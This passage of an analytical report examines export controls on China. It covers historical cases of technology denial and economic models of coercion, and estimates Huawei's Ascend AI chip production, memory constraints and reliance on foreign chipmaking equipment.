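NUDT may also have kept receiving some of the denied parts. The Federal Register's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) records that NUDT had kept procuring items since 2015 under another name, using four addresses not on the list.

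### LineShine and the difference between science and AI

In April 2021 the US government listed seven more Chinese supercomputing organisations, including the national centre in Shenzhen, and told exporters to expect refusals (Federal Register, 2021). Five years later that centre had the fastest machine on the Linpack ranking, LineShine, which reached 2.198 exaflops (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), against 1.809 for El Capitan, the American machine it displaced. LineShine was still first in November 2026 and also led on HPCG, where TaihuLight had done badly (TOP500, 2026). *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* dates the start of work on its hardware to only 2023 (Dongarra, 2026).

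LineShine is a modest machine for AI. Dongarra gives its peak as about 11 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers commonly use to train AI models. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, reaches about one petaflop in that format, so LineShine matches about 11,000 H100s on paper. That is roughly a twentieth of the computing performance of the 100,000-chip B200 cluster that RAND used for its comparison with Huawei. LineShine draws about 42 megawatts, while 11,000 H100s would draw about 8, not counting servers and cooling.

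Part of this gap exists because LineShine's designers also wanted the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need. But most of the big cloud companies don't submit their machines for ranking, and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California, who thought LineShine would not make the top five if they did.

It is also unclear how much of the machine's technology is Chinese. Dongarra's report does not identify the processor's manufacturer, its manufacturing process or the supplier of its high-bandwidth memory. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer, ending El Capitan's reign* infers by elimination that SMIC made the processor on a 7 nm-class process. The processor uses an instruction set from Arm, a British company.

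### A rocket engine and a navigation system

In 1991 India's space agency agreed to buy cryogenic rocket engines from Russia, along with the technology for making them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must stay extremely cold but give more thrust per kilogram than other common propellants. India needed one to launch heavy communications satellites. The United States objected that the technology could help India build missiles, and it imposed sanctions on both sides in 1992. The following year Russia agreed to withhold the technology, but it still sold India seven finished engines.

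India started its own cryogenic engine project in 1994. The first launch with the Indian engine failed in April 2010, and the next succeeded in January 2014, more than 20 years after Russia backed out. The Indian engine was about as powerful as the Russian one, a Soviet design from the 1960s. The United States had been flying hydrogen-fuelled upper stages since 1963.

China's BeiDou satellite navigation system is a less clear case of denial, because Washington never cut China off from the civilian signal of GPS, the American system. It did reserve the encrypted military signal for itself and its allies, and it could degrade the civilian one. China approved BeiDou in 1994, so, as with TaihuLight, the work was under way before the event that supposedly provoked it. Chinese accounts often trace the programme to the Taiwan Strait crisis of March 1996, when, according to a retired Chinese officer,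 the army lost track of missiles because GPS failed. BeiDou offered regional service in 2012 and global service in 2020, 25 years after GPS became fully operational. Its accuracy is broadly comparable to that of GPS.

### Memory chips and airliner engines

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company with a new $5 billion-plus factory for making DRAM, the standard memory chip in computers. On 30 October 2018 the US government put it on the Entity List. Two days later the Justice Department announced charges that Jinhua had stolen trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, *Securing Technological Leadership?*). American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the factory, and Jinhua's Taiwanese partner, UMC, stopped developing the manufacturing process. Jinhua did not become a significant producer in the years that followed. An American judge acquitted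 it in 2024.

Denial stopped one Chinese company, but another, CXMT, began selling DRAM in 2019. The US government had not listed CXMT, so it could still buy American machines, and it accounts for most of the rise in China's share of the memory market that CSIS described.

China has taken longer to replace foreign airliner engines. Western companies sell it complete engines but do not share how they make them. Turbine blades must withstand gas hotter than their own melting point, so manufacturers grow each blade as a single metal crystal with cooling channels inside. China's C919 airliner entered service in 2023 with engines from CFM, a joint venture of America's GE and France's Safran. A Chinese state company has been working on a replacement, the CJ-1000A, since the early 2010s. When the United States suspended engine exports for the C919 for several weeks in 2025, no Chinese engine was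 ready to replace them.

### What the successes had in common

| Denied technology | When | Substitute | Years | Compared with the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel processors for Tianhe-2 | 2015 | Matrix-2000 accelerator | Under 3 | Peak of 94 petaflops in 2017, against 110 planned with Intel for 2015 |
| American parts for the Shenzhen centre | 2021 | LineShine | 5 | First on Linpack, far behind the largest AI clusters |
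| Russian rocket engine technology for India | 1993 | India's own engine | About 20 | Similar to a 1960s design |
| Military GPS signal for China | From the start | BeiDou | 26, from approval to global service | Comparable with GPS |
| American machines for Fujian Jinhua | 2018 | None of significance | – | A rival that could still buy the machines reached the market |
| Know-how for airliner engines | Long-standing | CJ-1000A, in development | More than 10 by 2025 | Not ready for airline service in 2025 |

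State money cannot explain the difference between success and failure, because all six efforts had it.

Whether the required performance was fixed explains more. A rocket engine that can put a satellite into orbit is still useful 20 years late, and so is a navigation system accurate to a few metres. Airlines, however, compare a new engine with the best one on sale, and CFM's current model burns about 15 per cent less fuel than the one before it. The supercomputers don't fit this explanation, because their frontier moved quickly and China kept up by joining large numbers of chips and accepting higher electricity use and more programming work. An airliner cannot make up for weak engines by carrying more of them. AI compute is closer to the supercomputers in this respect, as RAND's estimate of three Huawei chips for each B200 suggests, provided that China can make enough chips.

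All four successes also had the state as their first customer, and it was willing to pay for a machine that was awkward to program or a satellite system that duplicated a free one. Jinhua and the CJ-1000A had to win commercial buyers who could choose a better foreign product. China does use its own engines in fighter aircraft, because an air force can tolerate a shorter engine life than an airline can. Beijing's block on H200 imports similarly gives Chinese AI chips some protection from foreign competition, but it hurts the companies that have to use them.

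The number of specialised suppliers a country must replace also matters, which makes the supercomputers less encouraging for China than they look. Their builders replaced a chip design, which one capable team can do in a few years. Jinhua would have had to replace dozens of types of factory machine, each developed over decades by a specialist company, and no country did that in any of the six cases.

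Access to foreign products can speed up a domestic substitute if they help a country make it, or slow it down if they can be used in its place. Mellanox's network and SMIC's foreign machines helped TaihuLight by supplying what its Chinese processor needed. The engines that Russia sold to India and CFM sold to China probably slowed work on domestic engines by making it less urgent. A country is most likely to build its own version of a technology if it cannot buy the finished product but can still buy everything needed to make it. Washington's controls came close to creating this situation after 2022, whereas CSET's plan would have created the opposite one.

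Six cases cannot settle which of these explanations matters most, particularly as several of them point the same way in the same cases.

### Why famous cases mislead

People remember a denial when the target does something spectacular in response. Few histories are written about companies that quietly closed a project or went on buying an inferior product. Suppose there have been 20 denials, and five led to a good substitute. If all five successes became famous but only five of the 15 failures did, the success rate among the famous cases would be 50 per cent, while the true rate would be 25 per cent.

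The bias can also run the other way, because a program counted as a failure may still succeed later. In 2013, the same table would have listed India's engine as a failure. Jinhua has had eight years, and the airliner engine may need only a few more, so the number of failures can fall over time but cannot rise in the same way.

Governments also choose what to disclose. China stopped submitting new systems to the supercomputer ranking for several years, then submitted LineShine. One industry analyst told Reuters that the surprise was China's desire for recognition, not the machine's speed. Outsiders could easily have underestimated Chinese progress during the years without submissions, and they could now easily overestimate how far it extends because of one impressive entry.

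### What hundreds of listings did to Chinese buyers

A study of every listed company avoids some of these problems. Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the Federal Reserve and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, took the names of 732 Chinese organisations, including 497 companies, from three American export-control lists. They matched the names to a commercial database that records which companies supply which others and when each relationship began and ended.

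For the Chinese side, the researchers compared listed companies with Chinese companies that Washington had not listed, or not yet, from three years before a listing to three years after. Both groups had American suppliers before the listing. The researchers found no sign that the groups had begun to diverge before then, which supports treating any later divergence as an estimate of the listing's effect.

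Their coefficients imply that listed companies ended 70 to 76 per cent more relationships with American suppliers than they otherwise would have, and started 49 to 60 per cent more with Chinese ones. The total number of suppliers did not change significantly, but the Chinese share rose by about a third and the American share fell by a quarter or slightly more.

Listed companies also seem to have turned to suppliers in America's allies. Their suppliers in Europe, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and Canada had 14 to 17 per cent higher revenue after the listings, though profits did not clearly rise. The researchers cite ASML, whose lithography machines Chinese companies kept buying for years before the Dutch government restricted more of them.

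The American suppliers did worse. After adjusting for market movements, their share prices fell by about 2.5 per cent on average, a combined loss of $130 billion, and they did not find replacement customers within three years. They also ended 50 to 75 per cent more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared resale to a listed company or further controls. They started fewer new relationships in China too. The paper reports a fall of 60 to 68 per cent, but its coefficients imply about 40 per cent.

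This is better evidence for premise 1 than any of the famous cases, because it includes little-known companies. It is still imprecise, since the data contain only 211 yearly observations of listed companies. The higher estimate for new Chinese suppliers, 60 per cent, is compatible with anything from about 12 to 128 per cent. The database counts relationships and does not show whether the new supplier's product was as good as the old one's. It also draws on company filings and news reports, and a listed company has good reason to publicise a Chinese supplier and avoid mentioning an American one.

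The effect on the whole country is harder to estimate than the effect on individual companies. If a listed company signs up a Chinese chipmaker that was already working at full capacity, some other Chinese buyer goes without and national output stays the same. But unlisted companies may also have switched to Chinese suppliers out of fear, which would make the estimate too low. The data end in 2023 and mostly cover listings of individual companies, so they provide little evidence about the nationwide chip controls of October 2022.

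### Why a target might insure itself before any cut-off

Crosignani and colleagues measured what happened after a denial, while Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, explain why a government might act before one. In their model, a dominant country, the hegemon, sells something that companies elsewhere need. Their main example is American financial services.

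First, each government sets taxes and subsidies for its own companies. It can, for instance, subsidise a domestic alternative or restrict the foreign product. The hegemon then tells each foreign company to meet certain demands, such as a payment or a political concession, or lose access. The companies accept or refuse, and production takes place.

In the notation of the earlier leverage formula, a company makes V with the hegemon's product and A with its best alternative. If meeting the demands costs T, the company accepts as long as

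V − T ≥ A.

The hegemon therefore raises its demands until T = V − A, which leaves the company with A and gives the hegemon any benefit of the foreign product beyond that. A government that expects this has reason to raise A but not to care about V. In the model, a domestic alternative also improves as more domestic companies use it, so each purchase from the hegemon leaves the country's fallback slightly worse than it would otherwise be.

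Suppose the foreign product is worth 100 to a country and the neglected domestic one 60. The hegemon can extract 40, leaving the country with 60. If the government bans the foreign product, everyone uses the domestic one, which raises its value to 70. The ban is worth imposing and leaves the hegemon with nothing, although the country would have had 100 if nobody had threatened it. In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely, while the fuller version produces only a tendency in that direction.

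The hegemon can do better by limiting what it takes. If it credibly promises never to take more than a tenth of V, the country keeps 90 by staying, more than the 70 it would get by leaving, and the hegemon gets 10 instead of nothing. In this example, any promised share below 30 per cent keeps the customer. Chinese developers could therefore accept a light requirement, such as reporting very large training runs, as a condition of sale, provided Beijing believed that the demands would stay small. A demand for major political concessions would drive them away.

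The model fits chips imperfectly because its hegemon keeps selling to anyone who meets its terms, while the October 2022 controls offered China no terms to meet. It is a better guide to Scharre's plan than to those controls, and it also explains why YMTC began looking for substitutes before Washington had placed significant controls on it. According to the model, premise 1 gives too much importance to denial itself.

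The model also assumes that a country cannot build an alternative quickly after losing access, so it has to prepare beforehand. That seems right for rocket engines and chipmaking machines. But NUDT replaced an Intel accelerator in less than three years, so for some chip designs a government could wait until it loses access before building an alternative.

Clayton and colleagues also find that power grows disproportionately as the hegemon's share of supply approaches 100 per cent. A standard formula from trade economics shows why. If a buyer loses suppliers that accounted for a share s of its spending, its costs rise by a factor of

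(1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)),

where ε measures how easily it can switch between suppliers. With ε at 5, losing suppliers with 95 per cent of the market multiplies costs by 2.1. At 85 per cent the factor is 1.6, and at 75 per cent it is 1.4. The first ten points of market share that a rival wins therefore remove much more of the hegemon's power than the next ten.

On this reasoning, the American, Dutch and Japanese share of the chipmaking equipment market is so high that even small Chinese gains would do the West substantial harm. But the formula treats all types of equipment as interchangeable. A fab that can buy Chinese etching machines but no lithography machine still cannot make chips, whatever China's average market share.

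## What Huawei and its Chinese suppliers can produce

Premise 2 is that China's substitutes become good enough and plentiful enough for advanced AI. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main test of this premise because they provide roughly 80 per cent of the AI compute that Chinese chip designers produce. The supply of AI chips depends on whichever part is scarcest, which for Huawei in 2026 was memory.

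### From design to finished chip

The current Ascend generation is the 950. Huawei designs the chip, and SMIC makes its compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. A packaging company then mounts two of these dies beside the memory on a finely wired base. Developers program the chip through CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, explained in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025) that Huawei sells the same dies with two kinds of memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and suits the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the whole prompt. That stage takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data. The 950DT is for training and for writing the answer, which requires fetching the model from memory repeatedly. Its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR.

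Each version of the 950 runs at about one petaflop in 8-bit arithmetic, half the speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950 in 4-bit arithmetic. The 950 also scores lower on total processing performance (TPP) than Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, at about 8,000 compared with 12,500. TPP, a measure used in American export controls, is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire interprets the drop as a possible sign that Chinese fabs cannot make powerful chips in quantity.

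### SMIC's yields

A single defect can ruin a die, and a large die is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work, called the yield, is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A),

where A is the area of the die and D the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, illustrates the problem with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent. The same defect rate would give a yield of about 18 per cent for the 910C's dies, which measure 665 square millimetres, and 35 per cent for the 950's, which measure 400. Huawei probably shrank its dies for this reason, since it gets about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. Actual yields may be higher, because Huawei can switch off faulty cores and sell the chip as a slower version. SMIC does not publish them.

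At a 35 per cent yield, one wafer provides about 50 working dies, enough for 25 chips. To make 1.5 million chips like the 950, SMIC would need about 60,000 wafers a year, or 5,000 a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by the research company SemiAnalysis, conservatively forecasts that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. If both figures are about right, making 1.5 million Ascends would take less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity.

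Other products compete for that capacity. Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said in September 2026 that China's advanced fabs could not keep up with demand from phones and AI chips, according to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), a Chinese article about Huawei's shortage of AI chips. Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was still getting network switches and server processors from TSMC through shell companies, which would have left more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend chips. Low yields also make each chip more expensive, even when there are enough wafers.

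SMIC is three to five years behind TSMC, according to CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip supply chain stands in 2026* (2026). SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. The gap is partly because SMIC lacks EUV machines. American Affairs reports that SMIC has come under pressure to push its existing foreign equipment to the limit to make Huawei's most advanced designs.

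### The shortage of memory

A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. In December 2024 the United States restricted HBM sales to China but gave suppliers about a month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that month, according to Patel and colleagues, who put China's total purchases at 13 million, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

Once this stockpile runs out, Huawei depends mainly on CXMT, which CEIAS places three to four years behind the leading memory makers. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that without the memory shortage, Huawei could have made more than 5 million. During the 2025 trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

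Huawei uses the 950PR to get around its shortage of HBM. Epoch AI thinks the chip uses something close to the low-power memory found in phones and laptops, which CXMT already made in large quantities. Patel and colleagues had dismissed this kind of memory as unsuitable for running leading models on a large scale. Huawei uses it only for the stage of work it hampers least, and keeps its HBM for the 950DT.

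### 1.5 million chips in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. To compare them with Nvidia's chips, Epoch converts both into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same compute on paper. A 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about 0.79. The last column is the number of chips in each group multiplied by these ratios.

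| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | about 880,000 |

By the same method, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei will make, and each provides nearly seven times as much compute, so Huawei's output measured in compute is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. At the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favourable to Huawei, the share reaches 6 per cent.

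The number of 910Cs comes mostly from an estimate of how much of the stockpile is left. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80 per cent of the 13 million foreign memory stacks, or 10.4 million, and that a fifth of packages fail. Production in late 2024 and 2025 would then have used about 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 chips, and using memory smuggled in 2025 would have saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000.

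The figures for smuggling are the least reliable. Epoch AI infers them from unusual revenue increases at two distributors of Samsung memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result speculative. The estimated number of 950DTs with Chinese HBM depends heavily on timing, because CXMT's production grew quickly during the year and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Accounting for both cuts the estimate by three quarters. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei uses the 96-gigabyte version of the 950DT. If every chip had the full 144 gigabytes, the same memory would supply 160,000 chips instead of 240,000.

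Huawei's statements in October suggest the total may be too high. Huxiu reports that Xu told journalists the 950PR was on sale but volumes were still small. Large systems built from the 950DT were still in testing, and Xu expected deliveries in quantity around the end of the year or early in 2027. If Huawei finished no 950DTs in 2026 and only half the expected 950PRs, its output would be about 530,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.3 per cent of Nvidia's. This case is pessimistic because Huawei could have been making chips for months before delivering complete systems.

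### Chips assembled in China from foreign parts

Chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units in the table and 43 per cent of the compute. Earlier output depended even more on foreign parts. A teardown of the 910C found compute dies from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million compute dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs with two dies each. Together these chips contain 2 to 2.2 million dies, fewer than TSMC supplied, so the shipments are not evidence that SMIC could make Ascend dies in large numbers. McGuire suspects SMIC made few or none, whereas Patel and colleagues thought it was making many, which then had to wait for memory.

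The 950 is a better test of Chinese manufacturing than Huawei's older chips, which TSMC's dies were for. In the table, 950s with Chinese memory, fast or slow, come to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.2 per cent of Nvidia's output. This is the best estimate of what Huawei can make without foreign chips or memory, though SMIC and CXMT both still rely on foreign machines.

### Why the estimates differ

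| Source | Chips in 2025 | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 |
| McGuire, December 2025, median case | 400,000 | 1 million |
| McGuire, December 2025, high case | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The forecasts for 2026 differ mainly in which memory they count. In their SemiAnalysis forecast, Patel and colleagues assumed that the stockpile of foreign HBM would be gone and counted only chips with Chinese HBM. Epoch AI's figure for those chips is almost the same, at 240,000. Its total reaches 1.5 million because it also includes chips made with the rest of the stockpile or with smuggled memory, and the 950PR, which Huawei announced ten days after the SemiAnalysis forecast appeared.

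McGuire did not model memory supply. The median case starts from the top of the range given by people familiar with Huawei's plans, and the high case doubles that figure. McGuire describes 800,000 chips in 2025 as twice the highest public estimate, but Patel and colleagues had already published a figure of 805,000. McGuire says SemiAnalysis estimated 200,000 to 300,000 for 2025, which is close to SemiAnalysis's own forecast for 2026. McGuire intended the high case as an extreme for 2025, but it is close to what both SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think happened.

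Huawei's output remains a small fraction of Nvidia's even under high estimates. In McGuire's high case, Huawei produces 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, expected China's output to be 1 to 2 per cent of American production in 2026. Nvidia is so far ahead in the number and speed of its chips that doubling Huawei's production would raise its percentage of Nvidia's compute by only a couple of points. These sources share some evidence, and Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's growth from SemiAnalysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently.

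### Growth to 2030

SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75 per cent of this memory in 2026 but only 65 per cent in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would grow from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028. Nvidia's output would approach 100 million in 2028, so Huawei's would rise from half a per cent of Nvidia's to about 1 per cent.

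An eightfold increase makes so little difference because Nvidia's chips are also improving. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and its chips provide 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte. Together, these give Nvidia nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but the gap in compute per gigabyte grows to about nine times, leaving Nvidia about 100 times ahead. The 2028 estimate depends on how much memory Nvidia puts in its Rubin Ultra chip, which it may not have decided yet. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, Nvidia is more than 20 times ahead.

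These projections leave out the slower memory used in the 950PR, so they understate what Huawei could make from Chinese parts. Huawei's published plans for later chips do not include such memory, but the company could change them. Huawei could also raise its output by smuggling in HBM. If it smuggled in ten times as much as it could get at home in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible.

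Epoch AI also considers an optimistic scenario for 2030. China's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30 per cent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei makes only the Ascend 980, which has no published specifications but which Epoch AI assumes is eight times as fast as the 950. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, or 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Nvidia's output will presumably have grown by 2030.

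In absolute terms, Huawei's output in the optimistic scenario would be enormous. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (range 1.8 to 4.8 million), including smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Huawei would make four to six times the 2.8 million in a single year. ChinaTalk also cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's leading chip designers had supplied a total of 20 million H100-equivalents so far. Premise 2 could therefore still hold as a claim that China will have enough compute for systems that are advanced by today's standards, even if Huawei doesn't catch up with Nvidia.

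Huawei is counting on LogicFolding, a method of stacking compute dies to fit more transistors into the same area, for the years after 2030. It is trying the method first on phone processors, whose small dies are much easier to stack. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1 per cent of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, while Nvidia is likely to stack more advanced dies from 2028.

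### Linking thousands of weaker chips

Huawei is most competitive at connecting chips. A large model runs on many chips that must constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves expensive processors idle. Nvidia joins 72 chips in one rack through its fastest network. Huawei's CloudMatrix system joins 384, and its Atlas 950 SuperPoD is designed to join 8,192 in 160 cabinets.

Xu claimed that the SuperPoD would provide 6.7 times as much compute as the Nvidia system due in late 2026. But it uses about 114 times as many chips as the Nvidia system, which has 72, so each Nvidia chip provides about 17 times as much compute as an Ascend. The SuperPoD also takes up a hall of 1,000 square metres, while the Nvidia system is a single rack, and customers who need more compute can buy more racks.

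Using so many chips also makes them harder to connect. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending at once. Huawei cannot build such a network for 8,192 chips, so it links 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups in a SuperPoD. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but data for a distant chip passes through shared connections that may be congested. Huawei has not published measurements showing how much this slows real work.

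Mixture-of-experts models suit this design. They consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few for each piece of text. Huawei can spread the experts over thousands of chips so that each chip stores and computes less. Most messages between the chips are tiny, so the capacity of each connection matters less. If the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, a SuperPoD could make up for much of the weakness of its chips.

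Linking chips together does not ease the chip shortage. The 320,000 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate would fill 39 SuperPoDs. According to Huxiu, Huawei's next-generation Ascend 960 system replaces 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger ones and saves more than 550 kilowatts. Huawei now expects the first 960 chips in early 2027, about nine months ahead of the schedule Xu gave in 2025. AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) quotes an analyst who thought this pace would increase American anxiety, but an early launch is weak evidence of how many chips Huawei will produce.

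### A large share of a small market

Xu said in October 2026 that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China, judging by the data Huawei could collect, but gave no figures. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that Chinese suppliers would take nearly 90 per cent of the country's high-end AI chip market in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction* put Chinese suppliers' share of the AI server market at 41 per cent for 2025. *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called his Chinese competitors "giants".

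A company can dominate the Chinese market and still make only a small fraction of the compute Nvidia makes. Suppose that in one year Huawei supplies 880,000 H100-equivalents, other Chinese designers supply 220,000 and foreign companies supply 300,000. Huawei would have 63 per cent of the Chinese market, but the whole market would be 1.4 million H100-equivalents, about 6 per cent of what Nvidia makes in a year. Nvidia sells nearly all of its output outside China.

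Chinese buyers want far more than this. Liang (2026) reports in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Huawei had sold out of the 910C by August, and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. Xu said that Ascend fell far short of domestic demand. Quotes for a 950DT card rose to more than 250,000 yuan, or about $38,000, partly because memory had become more expensive. Epoch AI had assumed a price of $20,000, at which a B300 offers 3.4 times as much compute per dollar as the 950DT. If the 950DT costs $38,000, the B300 offers more than six times as much, for buyers who can get one at its usual price.

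A forecast from early 2026 put the computing power China would acquire that year at the equivalent of about 320,000 B300s, or roughly 800,000 H100s. Nearly half a million legally imported H200s would provide about 60 per cent of it, and Ascends made in China about 25 per cent. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Ascends made abroad through intermediaries. Nvidia's revenue from licensed sales in the two quarters to late October was less than $3.3 billion, enough for at most 140,000 H200s at the prices estimated earlier. Ascend production, if Epoch AI is right, was about four times the forecast level. The total was therefore within the forecast's range, but most of the compute came from Huawei.

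The American licences would have allowed China to buy about a million H200s, which is more compute than Huawei's entire output for 2026. In December 2025 McGuire thought China's refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But China also refused most of the H200s once they were on offer, which makes that explanation less likely.

### Training on Chinese chips

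Running a finished model on Huawei's Ascend chips is easier than training one, because training keeps thousands of chips working together for weeks and a fault in one can hold up the rest. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends with help from Huawei engineers, but according to Epoch AI they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Software was part of the problem, because Huawei's CANN is years behind Nvidia's CUDA.

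Other developers have succeeded. Huawei reported in 2025 that it had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascends, achieving 30 per cent of the chips' theoretical peak performance. China Telecom has reported training its TeleChat3 models, the largest of which has more than a trillion parameters, entirely on Ascends. These runs show that the hardware can train very large models, but they are weaker evidence that an ordinary customer could do the same. Huawei knows its own chips better than anyone, and China Telecom is a state-owned company with political reasons to use them.

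The leading Chinese developers still mostly train on Nvidia chips and use domestic ones to run the trained models, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). This is partly because the domestic chips are slower. DeepSeek researchers found that a 910C performed 60 per cent as well as an H100, while its specifications suggest 79 per cent. Estimates in H100-equivalents that rely on specifications therefore probably overstate the performance of Huawei's chips.

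The software is improving, partly because the shortage of Nvidia chips gives developers a reason to work on it. Huawei promised to open most of CANN's code to outside programmers by the end of 2025, and it designed the 950 to handle code written in a style closer to Nvidia's. In September 2026 DeepSeek published software components that let programmers use the same commands on Nvidia and Ascend chips. Each developer who moves to Ascend makes the move easier for the next one by finding faults and writing tools. Nvidia warned its investors in August that its absence from China was helping competitors gain customers and programmers.

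DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Their combined peak would be about 80 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. If DeepSeek could use 30 per cent of that, as Huawei did with its much smaller cluster, the data centre could perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. An American executive order of 2023 required developers to report training runs above that size. But DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models, and nobody has shown that so many Ascends can train a model together. The data centre would also take up half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expected Huawei to make in 2026.

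## Foreign machines in Chinese fabs: servicing, spare parts and replacements

Premise 3 is that China's substitutes need no input that the West can withhold. Huawei's Ascend chips do not yet satisfy this premise, because SMIC and CXMT make their processors and memory on foreign machines. China already owns those machines, but Western governments can still withhold new ones, as well as the parts, software and engineers that keep the existing ones running.

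China depends most on foreign immersion scanners, the most advanced kind of DUV lithography machine, which print finer patterns by keeping a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. Shilov reports that China has 343 of them, including 270 ASML machines that can produce 7 nm chips (*China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, 2026). A pseudonymous lithography engineer estimates that the fleet has about 350 machines worth more than $25 billion, or roughly $70 million each (@lithos_graphein, *Lithography War*, 2026). The fleet is still growing. China took 14 per cent of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026 (TrendForce, *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026*, 2026).

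### What wears out

A scanner's light comes from a laser that sends a high-voltage discharge through gas up to 6,000 times a second. Each discharge erodes the electrodes a little, so the chamber that holds them eventually has to be replaced. If a chamber lasts 60 billion pulses and the laser fires a third of the time, the fab needs a new one after about a year. The ultraviolet light also slowly damages the optics. Engineers have to recalibrate the machine regularly, and its software corrects for drift between visits.

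Scanner drift does the most harm to the most advanced chips. The repeated exposures that SMIC uses for 7 nm chips have to line up to within a few nanometres. A fab whose scanners had become slightly inaccurate could still make 28 nm chips for cars and appliances, but would have to throw away many more Ascend processors. Without service, China's output of AI chips would therefore probably fall before its output of ordinary chips.

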